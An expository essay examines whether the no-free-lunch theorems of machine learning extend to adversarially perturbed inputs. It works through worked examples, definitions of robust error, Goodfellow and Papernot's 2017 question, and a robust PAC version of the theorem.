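# No-Free-Lunch Theorems and Adversarial Robustness

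## What the no-free-lunch theorem says, and what an adversarial perturbation is

The no-free-lunch theorem, a result in machine learning theory, is usually summarized as the claim that all programs that learn from examples are equally good at predicting cases outside those examples, on average over every possible problem. A trained program that sorts inputs into classes is adversarially robust if its answers stay correct when somebody makes small, deliberate changes to the inputs. The theorem dates from the 1990s, and most of the work on robustness dates from about 2014 onward. In 2017 the machine learning researchers Ian Goodfellow and Nicolas Papernot asked whether the theorem extends to inputs that an attacker has altered.

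A *labelling* assigns the correct class to every possible input. A *classifier*, written h, also assigns a class to every input, but it may be wrong. A *learner* is a procedure that takes labelled training examples and returns a classifier. The theorem compares learners, whereas an attacker usually attacks one classifier.

### An average over every labelling

Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, compared learners by their error on inputs outside the training set. For any two learners A and B, there are as many labellings on which A beats B as labellings on which B beats A, provided the count weights each win by its size. With two classes, and one point of loss for each wrong answer, the average is the same for everybody:

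$$\mathbb{E}_{c}\left[\text{error of } A \text{ on unseen inputs}\right] = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

Here c runs over all labellings with equal weight. A coin toss has the same score.

(The scoring rule matters. In an earlier working paper, Wolpert (1995) noted that under quadratic loss, which penalises a numerical guess by the square of its distance from the truth, some learners do have an advantage on average. A guess in the middle of the range is never very far off. Right-or-wrong scoring offers no such middle.)

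Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, work through a case small enough to check by hand. A bowl of oatmeal is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes 2³ = 8 possible bowls. Each bowl is either tasty (T) or not (N), so there are 2⁸ = 256 labellings. A learner gets the correct labels of six bowls, all of them N, say, and must return a classifier for all eight. Four labellings still fit the data, one for each way of labelling the two remaining bowls. Compare a learner that continues the pattern with a contrarian that reverses it:

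| Correct labels of the two unseen bowls | Error of the learner that predicts N, N | Error of the learner that predicts T, T |
|---|---|---|
| N, N | 0 | 1 |
| N, T | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| T, N | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| T, T | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1/2 | 1/2 |

A learner that predicts N for one bowl and T for the other gets the same four numbers in a different order. The average is also 1/2 for each of the 63 labellings of the six known bowls that are not all N, so it is 1/2 over all 256 labellings of all eight bowls.

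The restriction to unseen inputs does real work here. Take a learner that memorises the six labels and guesses the other two. Over the full set of eight bowls it makes one mistake on average, an error of 1/8, while a learner that throws the data away averages 1/2. The whole of that gap comes from repeating labels that the learner already had. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, gives this as the reason for the choice: the ability to reproduce a training set is not usually what anyone wants to measure. Most of learning theory nevertheless counts every input, seen or unseen. Sterkenburg and Grünwald do not find the unseen-only measure clearly better once labels are noisy, because then there is still something to estimate about an input that the learner has already met. (The same kind of oatmeal may taste different tomorrow.)

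### What equal weighting assumes

The tie depends on the weights. If experience with oatmeal gives the labelling N, N a weight of 0.7 and each of the other three a weight of 0.1, the learner that continues the pattern has an expected error of 0.2 and the contrarian has 0.8.

Weighting all 256 labellings equally is the same as tossing a fair coin separately for each bowl. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf (2008), in *Statistical Learning Theory*, use the coin to explain why the theorem holds. If every label comes from its own toss, the training labels carry no information about the others, so no method could use them to predict the rest.

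Sterkenburg and Grünwald object that weighting all labellings equally assumes from the start that a learner can learn nothing about the next example from those it has seen, however many there are. Given that assumption, it is unsurprising that all learners tie. They also tie under some unequal weightings, but only those that keep a certain symmetry, and these are open to the same suspicion.

Wolpert replied in 1996 that unequal weights could as easily favour B as A, and that the two learners still perform equally well on average over all possible weightings. On this view, the uniform weighting is typical, and anyone who relies on a particular learner needs a reason to think that the world's weighting suits it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that this moves the problem up one level, because weighting the weightings equally also needs a justification, and that the burden of proof lies with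 whoever claims the learners perform equally well. They also doubt that a probability distribution over labellings of the world means very much. Philosophers and statisticians long ago gave up the uniform distribution as an account of an ideal reasoner's degrees of belief. If the distribution instead describes physical chance, it needs some account of the process that generates learning problems, and Wolpert does not supply a full one.

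A learner is *data-only* if its only input is training examples, which it maps to a classifier. For every data-only learner, there is some situation in which it does badly while another data-only learner does well. This weaker claim doesn't require any weighting of situations. It implies that no data-only learner is universal and that each has a built-in bias toward some labellings over others. Many standard methods are not data-only, because the user also supplies a model, such as a set of candidate classifiers. Learning theory can justify such a method relative to its model.

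Wolpert's later interpretation is milder than the slogan that all learners are equal. His 2020 chapter treats the uniform distribution as a tool for proving things about other distributions, and denies that the theorems recommend it. A learner's performance depends on how well it suits the problems it meets, and any gains on some labellings are offset by losses on the rest. His test case is cross-validation, which means holding back part of the training data, checking which of several learners predicts that part best, and using that learner. Anti-cross-validation uses the learner that predicts it worst. Over all labellings, anti-cross-validation wins as often as cross-validation when wins are weighted by size, yet it is hard to imagine a scientist who would prefer it. Wolpert concludes that cross-validation rests on an assumption about the world that nobody has yet formalised. Sterkenburg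 and Grünwald think ordinary learning theory already justifies cross-validation, relative to the list of learners being compared.

Algorithms A and B can perform equally well on average even if A beats B by a wide margin on a few labellings and loses by a narrow margin on many. Wolpert speculates that this kind of asymmetry could one day give a reason to prefer cross-validation, despite the equal averages.

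The two sides seem to differ little in practice. Neither claims that real problems are spread evenly over all labellings, and both accept that a learner working from data alone succeeds only where its bias fits the problem. They disagree about whether "all learners are equal on average" describes anything beyond the weighting used to compute the average. The objection seems right on this point, since the 1/2 in the oatmeal example comes from the coin tosses.

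### A bad problem for every learner

Learning theorists use the name "no free lunch" for another statement, one with no average over labellings in it. Hirata (2026), in *No-free-lunch theorem for machine learning*, gives it together with a proof that a computer can check line by line. Let A be any learner, and let the number m of training examples be less than half the number of possible inputs. Then there is a probability distribution D over labelled inputs with two properties:

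- some classifier makes no errors on D at all;
- with probability at least 1/7 over the draw of the m examples, A returns a classifier whose error on D exceeds 1/8.

So the problem is perfectly solvable, and A has a fair chance of failing at it. Sutherland's lecture notes *Lower Bounds / No Free Lunch* (2023) give a short proof of a closely related version. Suppose D draws from 2m inputs with equal probability, and a coin toss decides each input's label. The training set covers at most m inputs, so a fresh test input is new to the learner with probability at least 1/2, and any prediction on a new input is wrong half the time. The expected error, averaged over the coin tosses, is therefore at least 1/4. At least one labelling must do no better than this average, so it gives A an expected error of 1/4 or more, and that labelling is the bad problem.

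To get the constants, let p be the probability that A's error on the bad problem exceeds 1/8. The error is at most 1 when this happens and at most 1/8 otherwise, so 1/4 ≤ p + (1 − p)/8, which gives p ≥ 1/7.

The proof of the learning-theory form also uses coin tosses, but only to show that a bad labelling exists. The conclusion doesn't depend on weighting all labellings equally, so someone who rejects that weighting as a picture of the world can still accept it. But it is a weaker comparison between learners. Wolpert's theorem makes all learners equal on average, while the learning-theory form establishes only that for each learner A and sample size m, there is a problem on which A fails and some other learner succeeds (trivially, the one that ignores its data and always returns the right classifier). A could still be better than another learner B on every problem that anyone will ever care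 about. The learning-theory form also counts error over all inputs, including those in the training set.

If D is spread over k inputs instead of 2m, the same argument gives an average error of at least (1 − m/k)/2, which approaches 1/2, the error rate of guessing, as k grows. von Luxburg and Schölkopf state that for any learner, sample size and margin, there is a noiseless problem on which the learner's expected error is within that margin of 1/2. This is consistent with the fact that some simple learners, such as the nearest-neighbour rule with suitably many neighbours, approach the best possible error on every distribution as data accumulate. The theorem fixes the sample size before the problem is chosen, while the guarantee for nearest neighbours concerns the limit as the sample grows.

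Sutherland's version replaces the number of possible inputs with a measure of how flexible a class of classifiers is. The *VC dimension* d of a class is the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. Rules of the form "positive if the number is at least t" have d = 1. They can give a single number either label, but they can't label the smaller of two numbers positive and the larger negative. If the sample size m is at most d/2, every learner does badly on some problem, as before, but now a classifier in the class makes no errors on that problem. For any learner and any sample size, there is also a problem on which the error exceeds (d − 1)/(32m) with probability at least 1/100. Therefore, no learner can learn a class with infinite VC dimension, while for finite d this lower bound on the error shrinks as m grows. The robust no-free-lunch theorem for learning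 from samples builds on this version rather than on Wolpert's average.

### Adversarial examples and threat models

Neither theorem involves an attacker who alters the test inputs. Suppose a classifier correctly labels a greyscale photograph of a cat, 200 pixels by 200, in which each pixel has a whole-number brightness from 0 to 255. An attacker may raise or lower the brightness of each pixel by at most 2, so the photograph would look the same to a person. Each pixel has up to five permitted values, which gives up to 5⁴⁰⁰⁰⁰ permitted versions of the picture, a number with nearly 28,000 digits. The attacker needs only one that the classifier mislabels. Such a version is an *adversarial example*, and the change that produces it is an *adversarial perturbation*.

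Attacks of this kind succeed against real classifiers. In 2014, Szegedy and colleagues published pairs of images that people could not tell apart but that classifiers put in different classes. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, attribute much of the interest in the subject to this work.

The *perturbation set* U(x) contains the inputs that an attacker may substitute for x. It is usually a ball, meaning all points within some distance ε of x. For the photograph, the distance is the largest change to any one pixel, and ε is 2. For strings of zeros and ones, a natural choice of distance is the number of positions at which two strings differ.

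A *threat model* states the limits on the attacker more fully: what the attacker may change, know and aim for. The attacker may aim for any wrong answer or a specific one. Diochnos and colleagues distinguish what the attacker can access (the classifier, the correct labelling, the distribution of inputs) from how the attacker can access it. For example, one attacker may have a full description of the classifier, while another may only be able to submit inputs and see the answers. A threat model can also limit the attacker's computing power, but the mathematical definitions of robust error mostly leave this out. They depend only on whether a harmful point exists in U(x), even though finding it might be infeasible.

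*Adversarial training* is a common defence. At each step the training procedure takes an example x with label y, searches U(x) for the point on which the current classifier does worst, and adjusts the classifier to answer y at that point. Over m examples the aim is roughly

$$\min_h \; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \; \max_{z \in U(x_i)} \mathbf{1}\left[h(z) \neq y_i\right]$$

where the bracket is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. In practice the search is approximate and a smoother penalty stands in for the bracket. Note which label appears in the formula. It is the correct class of the original input, and the procedure attaches it to the altered input without checking that it still applies. For a cat photograph with slightly different pixels it surely does.

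### Three ways to count a robust error

Let the correct class of x be c(x). An attacker replaces x with some z in U(x), and the classifier outputs h(z). Whether h(z) is a mistake depends on what it is compared with, and Diochnos and colleagues found three comparisons in the literature.

- *Original-label robust error* is the chance that some z in U(x) has h(z) ≠ c(x). Their name for it is "corrupted instance".
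- *True-label robust error* is the chance that some z in U(x) has h(z) ≠ c(z). Their name is "error region".
- *Prediction-change robust error* is the chance that some z in U(x) has h(z) ≠ h(x). The correct labelling does not enter.

An input near a class boundary pulls them apart. Let a parcel count as heavy if it weighs at least 20 kg. One parcel weighs 20.05 kg, so it is heavy, and the attacker may change the weight by up to 0.1 kg in either direction. U(x) then runs from 19.95 to 20.15 kg and contains parcels of both classes. Consider three classifiers that differ only in where they put the cut-off:

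| Cut-off of the classifier | Original-label | True-label | Prediction-change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 kg (always correct) | error | no error | error |
| 19.8 kg (answers "heavy" throughout U(x)) | no error | error | no error |
| 20.2 kg (answers "light" throughout U(x)) | error | error | no error |

The flawless classifier fails on two of the three counts because it correctly labels a 19.95 kg parcel as light. The classifier with its cut-off at 19.8 kg passes on those two but fails on the third because it labels the same parcel as heavy.

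Which error count is appropriate depends on what the attacker changed. If the attacker took a little out of the parcel, the parcel is now light and the correct answer has changed, so true-label error is appropriate. If the attacker tampered with the scales, the parcel is as heavy as before and only the reading is wrong, so original-label error is appropriate.

Diochnos and colleagues also give conditions under which the error counts coincide. If no permitted change alters the correct class, so that c(z) = c(x) for every z in U(x), original-label error equals true-label error. If the classifier is also right on every unaltered input, prediction-change error equals both. Pictures that look alike to people plausibly meet the first condition, at least when human judgement determines the correct class.

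Even on random inputs, the same rule can be very robust by one count and fragile by the other against the same attacker. Diochnos and colleagues studied rules over random strings of bits that answer "yes" only if certain bits are all 1, and measured robustness as the average number of bits that an attacker must flip. Suppose, for instance, that the correct rule depends on 4 bits and the learned rule requires 40. To change the learned rule's answer, the attacker has to flip about 20 bits on average, since a random string usually lacks about half of the 40. To make the learned rule's answer wrong, the attacker never needs more than 5 flips, which are enough to make the correct rule say "yes" while the learned rule says "no".

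Researchers still disagree about which error to measure. Diochnos and colleagues argue for true-label error because it alone guarantees that the attacker has caused a misclassification, and because it gives a perfect classifier a robust error of zero. Liu (2026), in *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms*, works mainly with original-label error because nobody usually knows the correct class of an altered input. Liu calls a perturbation "relevant" if it changes the correct class and "irrelevant" if it does not, and warns that some claims in the literature contradict each other only because they rely on different definitions of robustness.

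## Goodfellow and Papernot's question about averages over all datasets

Goodfellow and Papernot discussed the no-free-lunch theorem twice in 2017 on the blog of CleverHans, their software library of attacks and defences. In February they wrote *Is attacking machine learning easier than defending it?* (Goodfellow and Papernot, 2017) to explain why attackers seemed to be winning. They argued that the theorem does not make all learners equally vulnerable to adversarial examples, although it seems to at first. The theorem holds only for somebody who assumes nothing about the structure of the problem, and anyone who studies adversarial examples already assumes that a small perturbation should not change the class.

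In June, Goodfellow and Papernot returned to the theorem in *The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning* and left the matter more open. They asked what sort of guarantee a classifier can have. Testing can't supply one, because finding n failures shows only that there are at least n, while a defender needs to know that there are at most n. The alternative is verification, a proof that covers a whole range of inputs. The verification programs of the time could prove that a classifier gives the same answer everywhere in some neighbourhood of a chosen input x.

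Goodfellow and Papernot saw two gaps in this. Nobody can list in advance every x that will turn up, and the neighbourhoods were somewhat arbitrary. Researchers used small balls because people agree that everything inside a small enough ball belongs to one class, but the real region of constant class is presumably larger and less regular.

The first gap led Goodfellow and Papernot to the no-free-lunch theorem. They wrote that verification systems might never work, because no classifier may ever be both fully accurate and fully robust. The hard part seemed to be classifying inputs correctly when they are near legitimate inputs the learner has never seen. Wolpert's theorem limits what a learner can do on new inputs even without an attacker. They called it an important open question whether the theorem extends to the adversarial setting.

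The average covers all possible datasets (all labellings, in the terms used above), including those "where small perturbations should not be ignored by the classifier". Goodfellow and Papernot wrote that the premise of averaging over all datasets no longer applies if attackers make only small perturbations.

In one labelling of the kind they had in mind, a greyscale photograph of 200 by 200 pixels is "even" if the brightness values of its pixels add up to an even number, and "odd" otherwise. Raising one pixel by 1 changes the correct class, so a classifier that ignored the change would be wrong, though no person could see the difference. Wolpert's average gives this labelling the same weight as the one that separates cats from everything else. Most labellings are even less orderly, as if each picture's class were decided by its own coin toss. For a group of just 20 nearly identical pictures,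 only about one labelling in 500,000 puts them all in the same class.

So the average consists almost entirely of problems in which tiny changes matter, while research on adversarial examples concerns problems in which they don't. The remark seems right, but it shows only that the theorem's premise fails. That means we can't use the theorem to conclude that all learners tie, but it doesn't mean that some learner is robust.

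Goodfellow and Papernot accordingly described two ways the contest could end. The attacker might have a lasting advantage, because it is statistically hard to predict the correct class of a new input. Or, with luck, the defender might have the advantage on a broad range of problems, and researchers could then design and verify algorithms that are guaranteed to be robust. In February they had compared the situation with two older contests. The defender seems to be ahead in cryptography, since under reasonable assumptions a sender can reliably keep a message secret. In physical conflict, the attacker seems to have the advantage, because a nuclear bomb is much easier to build than a city that can withstand one.

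### The wording of 2018

A year later, *Making Machine Learning Robust Against Adversarial Inputs* (Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot, *Communications of the ACM*, 2018) repeated the passage with slight changes. It kept the question and the two outcomes but dropped the word "where" from the sentence about the premise. That sentence now describes an average over every possible dataset, "including those with small perturbations, should not be ignored by the classifier". Without "where", "should not be ignored" has no sensible subject. A reader who tries to repair the sentence may conclude that datasets with small perturbations should not be left out of the average, which is close to the opposite of the point.

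In the 2017 wording, the classifier should not ignore small perturbations, and this applies only to datasets where a small change alters the correct class. Goodfellow and Papernot argued that Wolpert's average does not fit the adversarial setting because it includes these datasets. They were not telling the analyst to ignore small perturbations either. The February post leaves little doubt about this, since it states the assumption plainly. The 2018 article supports the same reading a few pages earlier, where Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot require limits on the attacker that rule out a true change of class. Someone who paints a yield symbol onto a stop sign, for example, has made a yield sign, and a classifier should recognise it as one.

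The article also gives an argument for each outcome. Attackers could win because there are so many possible inputs. Even a fairly short string of zeros and ones has more possible values than there are atoms in the universe, and it seems unlikely that a classifier could handle all of them acceptably. But as classifiers improve, attackers may find it impractical to locate the remaining errors, particularly if they can't see inside the classifier, and this would favor the defender. Robust error doesn't measure how hard it is to find an adversarial example, so a defender could be safe in practice and still have a high robust error.

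### A trade-off when data are limited

For a preliminary discussion of their question, Goodfellow and Papernot referred readers to *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), a 2016 survey by Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues. In it, Papernot and his colleagues prove what they call a no-free-lunch theorem for adversarial learning, but it has little in common with Wolpert's. The name alludes to a result about data privacy, where protecting people's records makes the data less useful.

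The theorem concerns a fixed set H of candidate classifiers and a fixed distribution D of labelled inputs. Let L be the lowest expected loss that any member of H achieves on D. An attacker, who turns up with probability q, replaces D with another distribution at test time. The attack is *α-effective* if even the best member of H against the new distribution has a loss of L + α on it. Any classifier in H then has a loss of at least L when the attacker stays away and at least L + α when the attacker appears, so its expected loss is at least

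$$(1-q)L + q(L+\alpha) = L + q\alpha$$

For example, if L is 0.04, α is 0.2 and the attacker appears a quarter of the time, every classifier in H has a loss of at least 0.09. Choosing a classifier at random from H doesn't help, because an average of losses is never below the smallest of them.

The definition compares the best classifiers in H, not the one the defender has deployed. Papernot and colleagues explain why with a drawing. Two groups of points lie in a plane, and a straight line separates them well except in the top left corner, where the true border winds. Few points fall in that corner, so a learner restricted to straight lines can neglect it and still score well. The attacker then draws all test inputs from the corner. Adding corner points to the training data could correct a badly placed line, but it would not make any straight line follow the winding border.

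A larger set of candidates, for instance one that includes curves, does help. Suppose the larger set lowers the best achievable loss by at least β. Papernot and colleagues prove that some classifier in it has an expected loss below L + qα − β. With β = 0.03, the figure of 0.09 falls to below 0.06. This requires the attacker to keep using the attack that was effective against the smaller set, because an attack that is effective against the larger one brings the first bound back. The defender also needs enough data to pick out the right curve. A defender with a fixed dataset may overfit, choosing a curve that follows accidents of the sample, and has to find the best compromise by trial and error.

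The trade-off is therefore between flexibility and the amount of data. Papernot and colleagues deny that accuracy and robustness conflict as such, on the ground that nobody can manipulate a classifier that is right on every possible input. (As the parcel example showed, that holds only if one counts true-label errors.)

This does little to answer the 2017 question. The lower bound follows in one line from the definition of an α-effective attack, so the substantive question is whether such attacks exist. Papernot and colleagues think it reasonable to assume that they are common, but leave open when they exist and what they require of the attacker. The theorem doesn't limit the attacker to small perturbations, and it doesn't average over labellings. The 2018 conference version of *SoK*, by Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, no longer lists the theorem among its contributions, and the conclusions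 replace the section on it.

### Six inputs in two clusters

A small example, not taken from any paper, lets us check by counting whether Wolpert's tie still holds when an attacker can change the inputs. The six possible inputs form two clusters, A = {a₁, a₂, a₃} and B = {b₁, b₂, b₃}. An attacker may replace an input with any member of its cluster, so U(x) is the whole cluster containing x. Each input has one of two classes, T or N, so there are 2⁶ = 64 possible labellings. The learner sees only the correct label of a₁ and returns a classifier h for all six inputs.

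When the test input is b₁ and there is no attacker, every learner has an average accuracy of 1/2 over all 64 labellings, as Wolpert's theorem requires.

When the attacker acts and we count by true labels, h is robustly correct only if it gives the right answer at b₁, b₂ and b₃. Their labels are three separate coin tosses, so h matches all three with probability 1/8, whatever it answers. All learners therefore still tie, but with a lower score. In a cluster of 20 inputs, each would score about one in a million. In February, Goodfellow and Papernot rejected the reading that all learners are equally vulnerable, but that reading is correct if we keep the uniform average and count by true labels.

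(The choice of B matters. An attacker who starts from a₂ can move to a₁, whose label the learner knows. A learner that memorises this label scores 1/4 by true labels, and one that contradicts it scores 0. The tie needs a perturbation set with no training inputs in it, just as Wolpert's original result needs a test input outside the training set.)

Learners no longer tie when we count by original labels, because h must then output c(b₁), the correct class of the input before the attack, at all three points of B. If h is constant on B, it succeeds with probability 1/2. If it varies on B, at least one output differs from c(b₁), so it always fails.

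The learners that score 1/2 have not learned anything, though. One of them answers T to every input, and it still beats a flawless classifier, which agrees with c on all six inputs. The flawless classifier passes only when c is constant on B, as it is in 2 of the 8 ways to label the cluster, so its average is 1/4. Original-label error makes sense if small changes never alter the correct class, but when it is averaged over labellings in which they usually do, it favours classifiers that give the same answer across the cluster even where that answer is wrong.

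The assumption in the February post removes this oddity. Keep only the labellings that are constant on A and constant on B. There are 4 of them, and the other 60 get a weight of zero. (This is an extreme case of the unequal weighting discussed earlier.) The two ways of counting robust errors now agree, because no permitted change alters the correct class. For the test input b₁, the averages are:

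| Labellings in the average | Answers of h on B | Accuracy without an attacker | True-label robust accuracy | Original-label robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 64 | All the same | 1/2 | 1/8 | 1/2 |
| All 64 | Not all the same | 1/2 | 1/8 | 0 |
| The 4 constant on each cluster | All the same | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| The 4 constant on each cluster | Not all the same | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |

Averaged over the 4 labellings, learners differ in accuracy on cluster A even without an attacker. The label of a₁ determines the labels of a₂ and a₃, so a learner that copies it across the cluster is always right about both, even under attack. A contrarian learner, which gives a₂ and a₃ the opposite label, is always wrong about them. If each learner gives a single answer throughout B, robust accuracy over the five unseen inputs is (2 × 1 + 3 × 1/2)/5 = 0.7 for the copier and 0.3 for the contrarian.

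However, no learner can do better than 1/2 in cluster B. If each cluster is treated as a single input, the 4 remaining labellings are all the possible labellings of two inputs, so Wolpert's theorem applies to the clusters. With 1,000 clusters and training examples from 100 of them, the assumption would determine the label of every input in those 100, but every learner would still average 1/2 on the other 900. To do better there, a learner needs some further assumption about how the labels of different clusters are related.

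So Goodfellow and Papernot's 2017 question has no single answer, even in a world of six inputs. The theorem extends to attacked inputs if the average covers all labellings and errors are counted by true labels, but it fails if errors are counted by original labels. If the average covers only labellings that respect the clusters, the tie disappears within a cluster that the learner has sampled but remains between clusters. Anyone who claims that the theorem does or doesn't extend has to specify both the definition of error and the set of labellings.

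Cluster B also bears on the two outcomes that Goodfellow and Papernot described. They traced the attacker's possible advantage to the difficulty of predicting new inputs. Averaged over the 4 labellings, a classifier that gives a single answer throughout B has an accuracy of 1/2 whether or not anybody attacks it, so the attacker gains nothing from that difficulty. (*Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, a theoretical paper from September 2026, has a similar implication in a far more general setting. It proves that robust learning needs no more examples than ordinary learning in the worst case, up to a constant factor.) Verification would not help in cluster B either, because an engineer could prove that h never changes its answer there and the answer would still be wrong half the time.

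The example is easier for the defender than most real problems because its clusters don't overlap, whereas small balls around neighbouring inputs usually do. Suppose parcels count as heavy from 20 kg. If a change of 0.1 kg never altered the correct class of any parcel, every parcel would have to be in the same class, because a chain of such changes leads from 1 kg to 40 kg. The assumption can hold for the parcels that actually turn up only if none of them weighs close to 20 kg. Similarly, the claim that small perturbations never change the class has to be limited to inputs that occur in practice, with gaps between the classes, unless the problem is trivial or no chain of small steps joins the classes.

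### A perturbed test set as a second distribution

In a 2026 chapter, Liu connects the theorem with robustness in another way, by starting with a single classifier and looking for a distribution on which it does badly. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf explain Wolpert's tie by pairing each distribution on which a classifier does well with an "inverse" one on which it does badly. Liu points out that knowing bad distributions exist is different from having a way to find them, and proposes using a perturbation to produce one.

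Draw inputs from a distribution D₁, replace each x with a perturbed version, and keep the correct class of the original x as the label. The result is a second distribution, D₂. The classifier's accuracy on D₂ is by construction its original-label accuracy on the perturbed inputs from D₁. This way of looking at an attack is older than Liu's chapter. Papernot and colleagues credit Brückner and colleagues with first treating altered test data as a change of distribution. Liu adds a formula for the second accuracy:

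$$A_{\text{robust}} = A(2S-1) + (1-S)$$

Here A is the classifier's accuracy on the unaltered inputs, and S is the share of inputs for which the perturbation does not change the prediction.

With two classes, the classifier is right about a perturbed input if it was right before the perturbation and its prediction stayed the same, or if it was wrong before and its prediction changed. If being right is independent of being stable, the first case has probability AS and the second (1 − A)(1 − S), and their sum is the formula above. For a classifier with A = 0.95 and S = 0.3, the first case contributes 0.285 and the second 0.035, so the accuracy on the perturbed inputs is 0.32.

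Liu points out that when S is below 1/2, the factor 2S − 1 is negative, so a more accurate classifier does worse on the perturbed inputs. With S still at 0.3, lowering A from 0.95 to 0.75 raises accuracy on them from 0.32 to 0.40. At S = 0, where the perturbation changes every prediction, this accuracy is 1 − A. With two classes, that is also the accuracy the classifier would have on the inverse distribution, where every label is reversed and the inputs are unchanged. Liu hopes that relations of this kind could lead to a constructive form of the no-free-lunch theorem that identifies which distributions suit which classifiers, and lists this among the open questions.

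The formula works well for some kinds of noise. Suppose that, with probability p, a fault replaces the classifier's answer with a coin toss, regardless of the input. Half of the tosses agree with the original answer, so S = 1 − p/2, and the formula gives (1 − p)A + p/2. Liu derives the same expression in a different way for depolarising noise, a standard model of faults in quantum computers. With this kind of noise, S never falls below 1/2, so increasing A never lowers the accuracy under noise.

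### Where the formula breaks down

Liu states the theorem for data and classifiers that are "unbiased", meaning that every class is equally common both among the correct labels and among the predictions. One step of the proof also requires the effect of the perturbation on a prediction to be independent of whether the prediction was correct, but the theorem doesn't list this as a condition.

Without independence, A and S do not determine the accuracy on the perturbed inputs. Take A = 0.95 and S = 0.3 again, with two classes, and let u be the share of inputs on which the classifier is wrong and its prediction stays the same. Since 5% of predictions are wrong, u lies between 0 and 0.05. The share of inputs that are right and unchanged is 0.3 − u, and the share that are wrong and changed is 0.05 − u. The accuracy on the perturbed inputs is therefore 0.35 − 2u, which can be anything from 0.25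 to 0.35. Under independence, u is 0.015 and the accuracy is 0.32.

A worst-case attacker changes a correct prediction whenever a permitted perturbation can do so. It leaves the input alone if the classifier is already wrong, because with two classes, changing a wrong prediction would make it correct. All the wrong predictions are therefore among the unchanged ones, so u is 0.05 and the robust accuracy is 0.25.

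A robust accuracy of 0.32 is impossible under a worst-case attack. Judged by the original labels, a classifier is robustly correct on x only if it gives the right answer throughout U(x), so its prediction can't change there. Robust accuracy therefore can't exceed the share of unchanged predictions, which is 0.3. The formula exceeds this limit because it counts as correct the 3.5% of inputs on which a perturbation turns a wrong answer into a right one, and an attacker has no reason to make those perturbations.

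For this attacker and two classes, the correct expression is A + S − 1. It rises with A at any fixed S, so the trade-off that Liu finds for S below 1/2 disappears. In practice S may fall as a learner gains accuracy, and a trade-off could then return, but that would depend on the learner and the data and wouldn't follow from the expression itself. Liu mentions early in the chapter that an adversary's perturbation is likely to depend on the input, while environmental noise more often does not, so Liu's formula seems better suited to noise.

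The second difficulty is the number of classes. Liu states the theorem for any number K of them, but the derivation above works only for two. With ten classes, a wrong prediction that changes may well change to another wrong class. If changed predictions spread evenly over the other K − 1 classes, only one in K − 1 of them lands on the right answer, and the formula should read

$$A_{\text{robust}} = AS + \frac{(1-A)(1-S)}{K-1}$$

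Suppose a classifier guesses at random among ten equally common classes, and guesses again independently after the perturbation. Then A and S are both 0.1, and so is the accuracy after the perturbation. Liu's formula gives 0.82, but including the factor 1/(K − 1) gives the correct value of 0.1. For A = 0.95 and S = 0.3, the correction is smaller, from 0.32 to about 0.29, because such an accurate classifier makes few wrong predictions before the perturbation.

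Liu's construction can also mislabel inputs in D₂, because it keeps the original label even when a perturbation changes the correct class. If an attacker moves a parcel from 20.05 kg to 19.95 kg, D₂ still labels it "heavy". D₂ may also contain a parcel that started out light and weighs 19.95 kg after the attack, and no classifier can match both labels. D₂ then no longer has one correct class for every input, as a problem in Wolpert's sense does, and some of the classifier's errors on it come from the labelling.

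Even when every label in D₂ is correct, the attacker chooses the perturbation after seeing the classifier. Papernot and colleagues describe this as a game in which the defender publishes a classifier and the attacker then decides how to alter each input, possibly with a penalty that grows with the size of the change. Two classifiers will generally face different versions of D₂, so their accuracies on the perturbed inputs come from different tests, each designed to make one of them fail. Wolpert's theorem compares learners' average performance over the same labellings, with the test inputs fixed independently of what the learners return. That average does not cover a D₂ that depends on the classifier, so a theorem about learners under attack has to include the attacker's choice.

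## Learning from samples: a robust no-free-lunch theorem and the bounds of 2026

Robust error accounts for the attacker's choice by counting a classifier as wrong on x if any point of U(x) fools it. With this definition, the no-free-lunch theorem from learning theory, that every learner fails on some solvable problem, holds almost unchanged for attacked inputs. Gourdeau, Lechner and Urner (2024) proved the robust version in *On the Computability of Robust PAC Learning*, while studying which robust learners a computer can run. They count errors by the original labels. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", the usual standard for learning from samples, which requires the learner's error to be small with high probability.

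### Pairs of inputs that share a point

Let m be the number of training examples. The proof uses 2m pairs of inputs, each with a 0-member and a 1-member, and the pairs must meet two conditions:

- the perturbation sets of the two members of a pair overlap, so an attacker can turn either member into the same point;
- the perturbation sets of a 0-member and a 1-member from different pairs do not overlap.

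This is easy to arrange on a number line. If an attacker can move an input by up to 1 and m = 2, the pairs (10, 12), (20, 22), (30, 32) and (40, 42) work, with shared points 11, 21, 31 and 41.

A coin toss for each pair decides which of its two members can occur. On heads it is the 1-member, whose correct class is 1, and on tails it is the 0-member, whose correct class is 0. The distribution D draws from the four surviving inputs with equal probability. The problem is solvable however the coins fall. Surviving inputs of different classes come from different pairs, so their perturbation sets don't overlap, and some classifier gives the right answer throughout all four sets.

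Suppose the learner's two examples are 10 (class 0) and 22 (class 1). They carry no information about the coins for the other two pairs, but the learner's classifier must still assign a class to 31. If it assigns class 0, an attacker can cause an error whenever 32 is the survivor by moving 32 to 31. If it assigns class 1, the attacker can do the same with 30 whenever 30 is the survivor. Each point is equally likely to be the survivor, so the attack succeeds with probability 1/2. A test input comes from an unseen pair with probability at least 1/2, so the expected robust error is at least 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4.

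At least one outcome of the coins must be this bad for the learner, and the calculation from the ordinary theorem then gives the same constants as before. For any learner, and any m for which such pairs exist, there is a distribution D with two properties. Some classifier has no robust error on D at all, and with probability at least 1/7 over the m examples, the learner's classifier has a robust error of at least 1/8. (The last line of the published proof has 1/8 where the expected error should be 1/4. This looks like a slip, since an expected error of 1/8 would not be enough to give the 1/7, and a companion lemma in the same paper has 1/4.)

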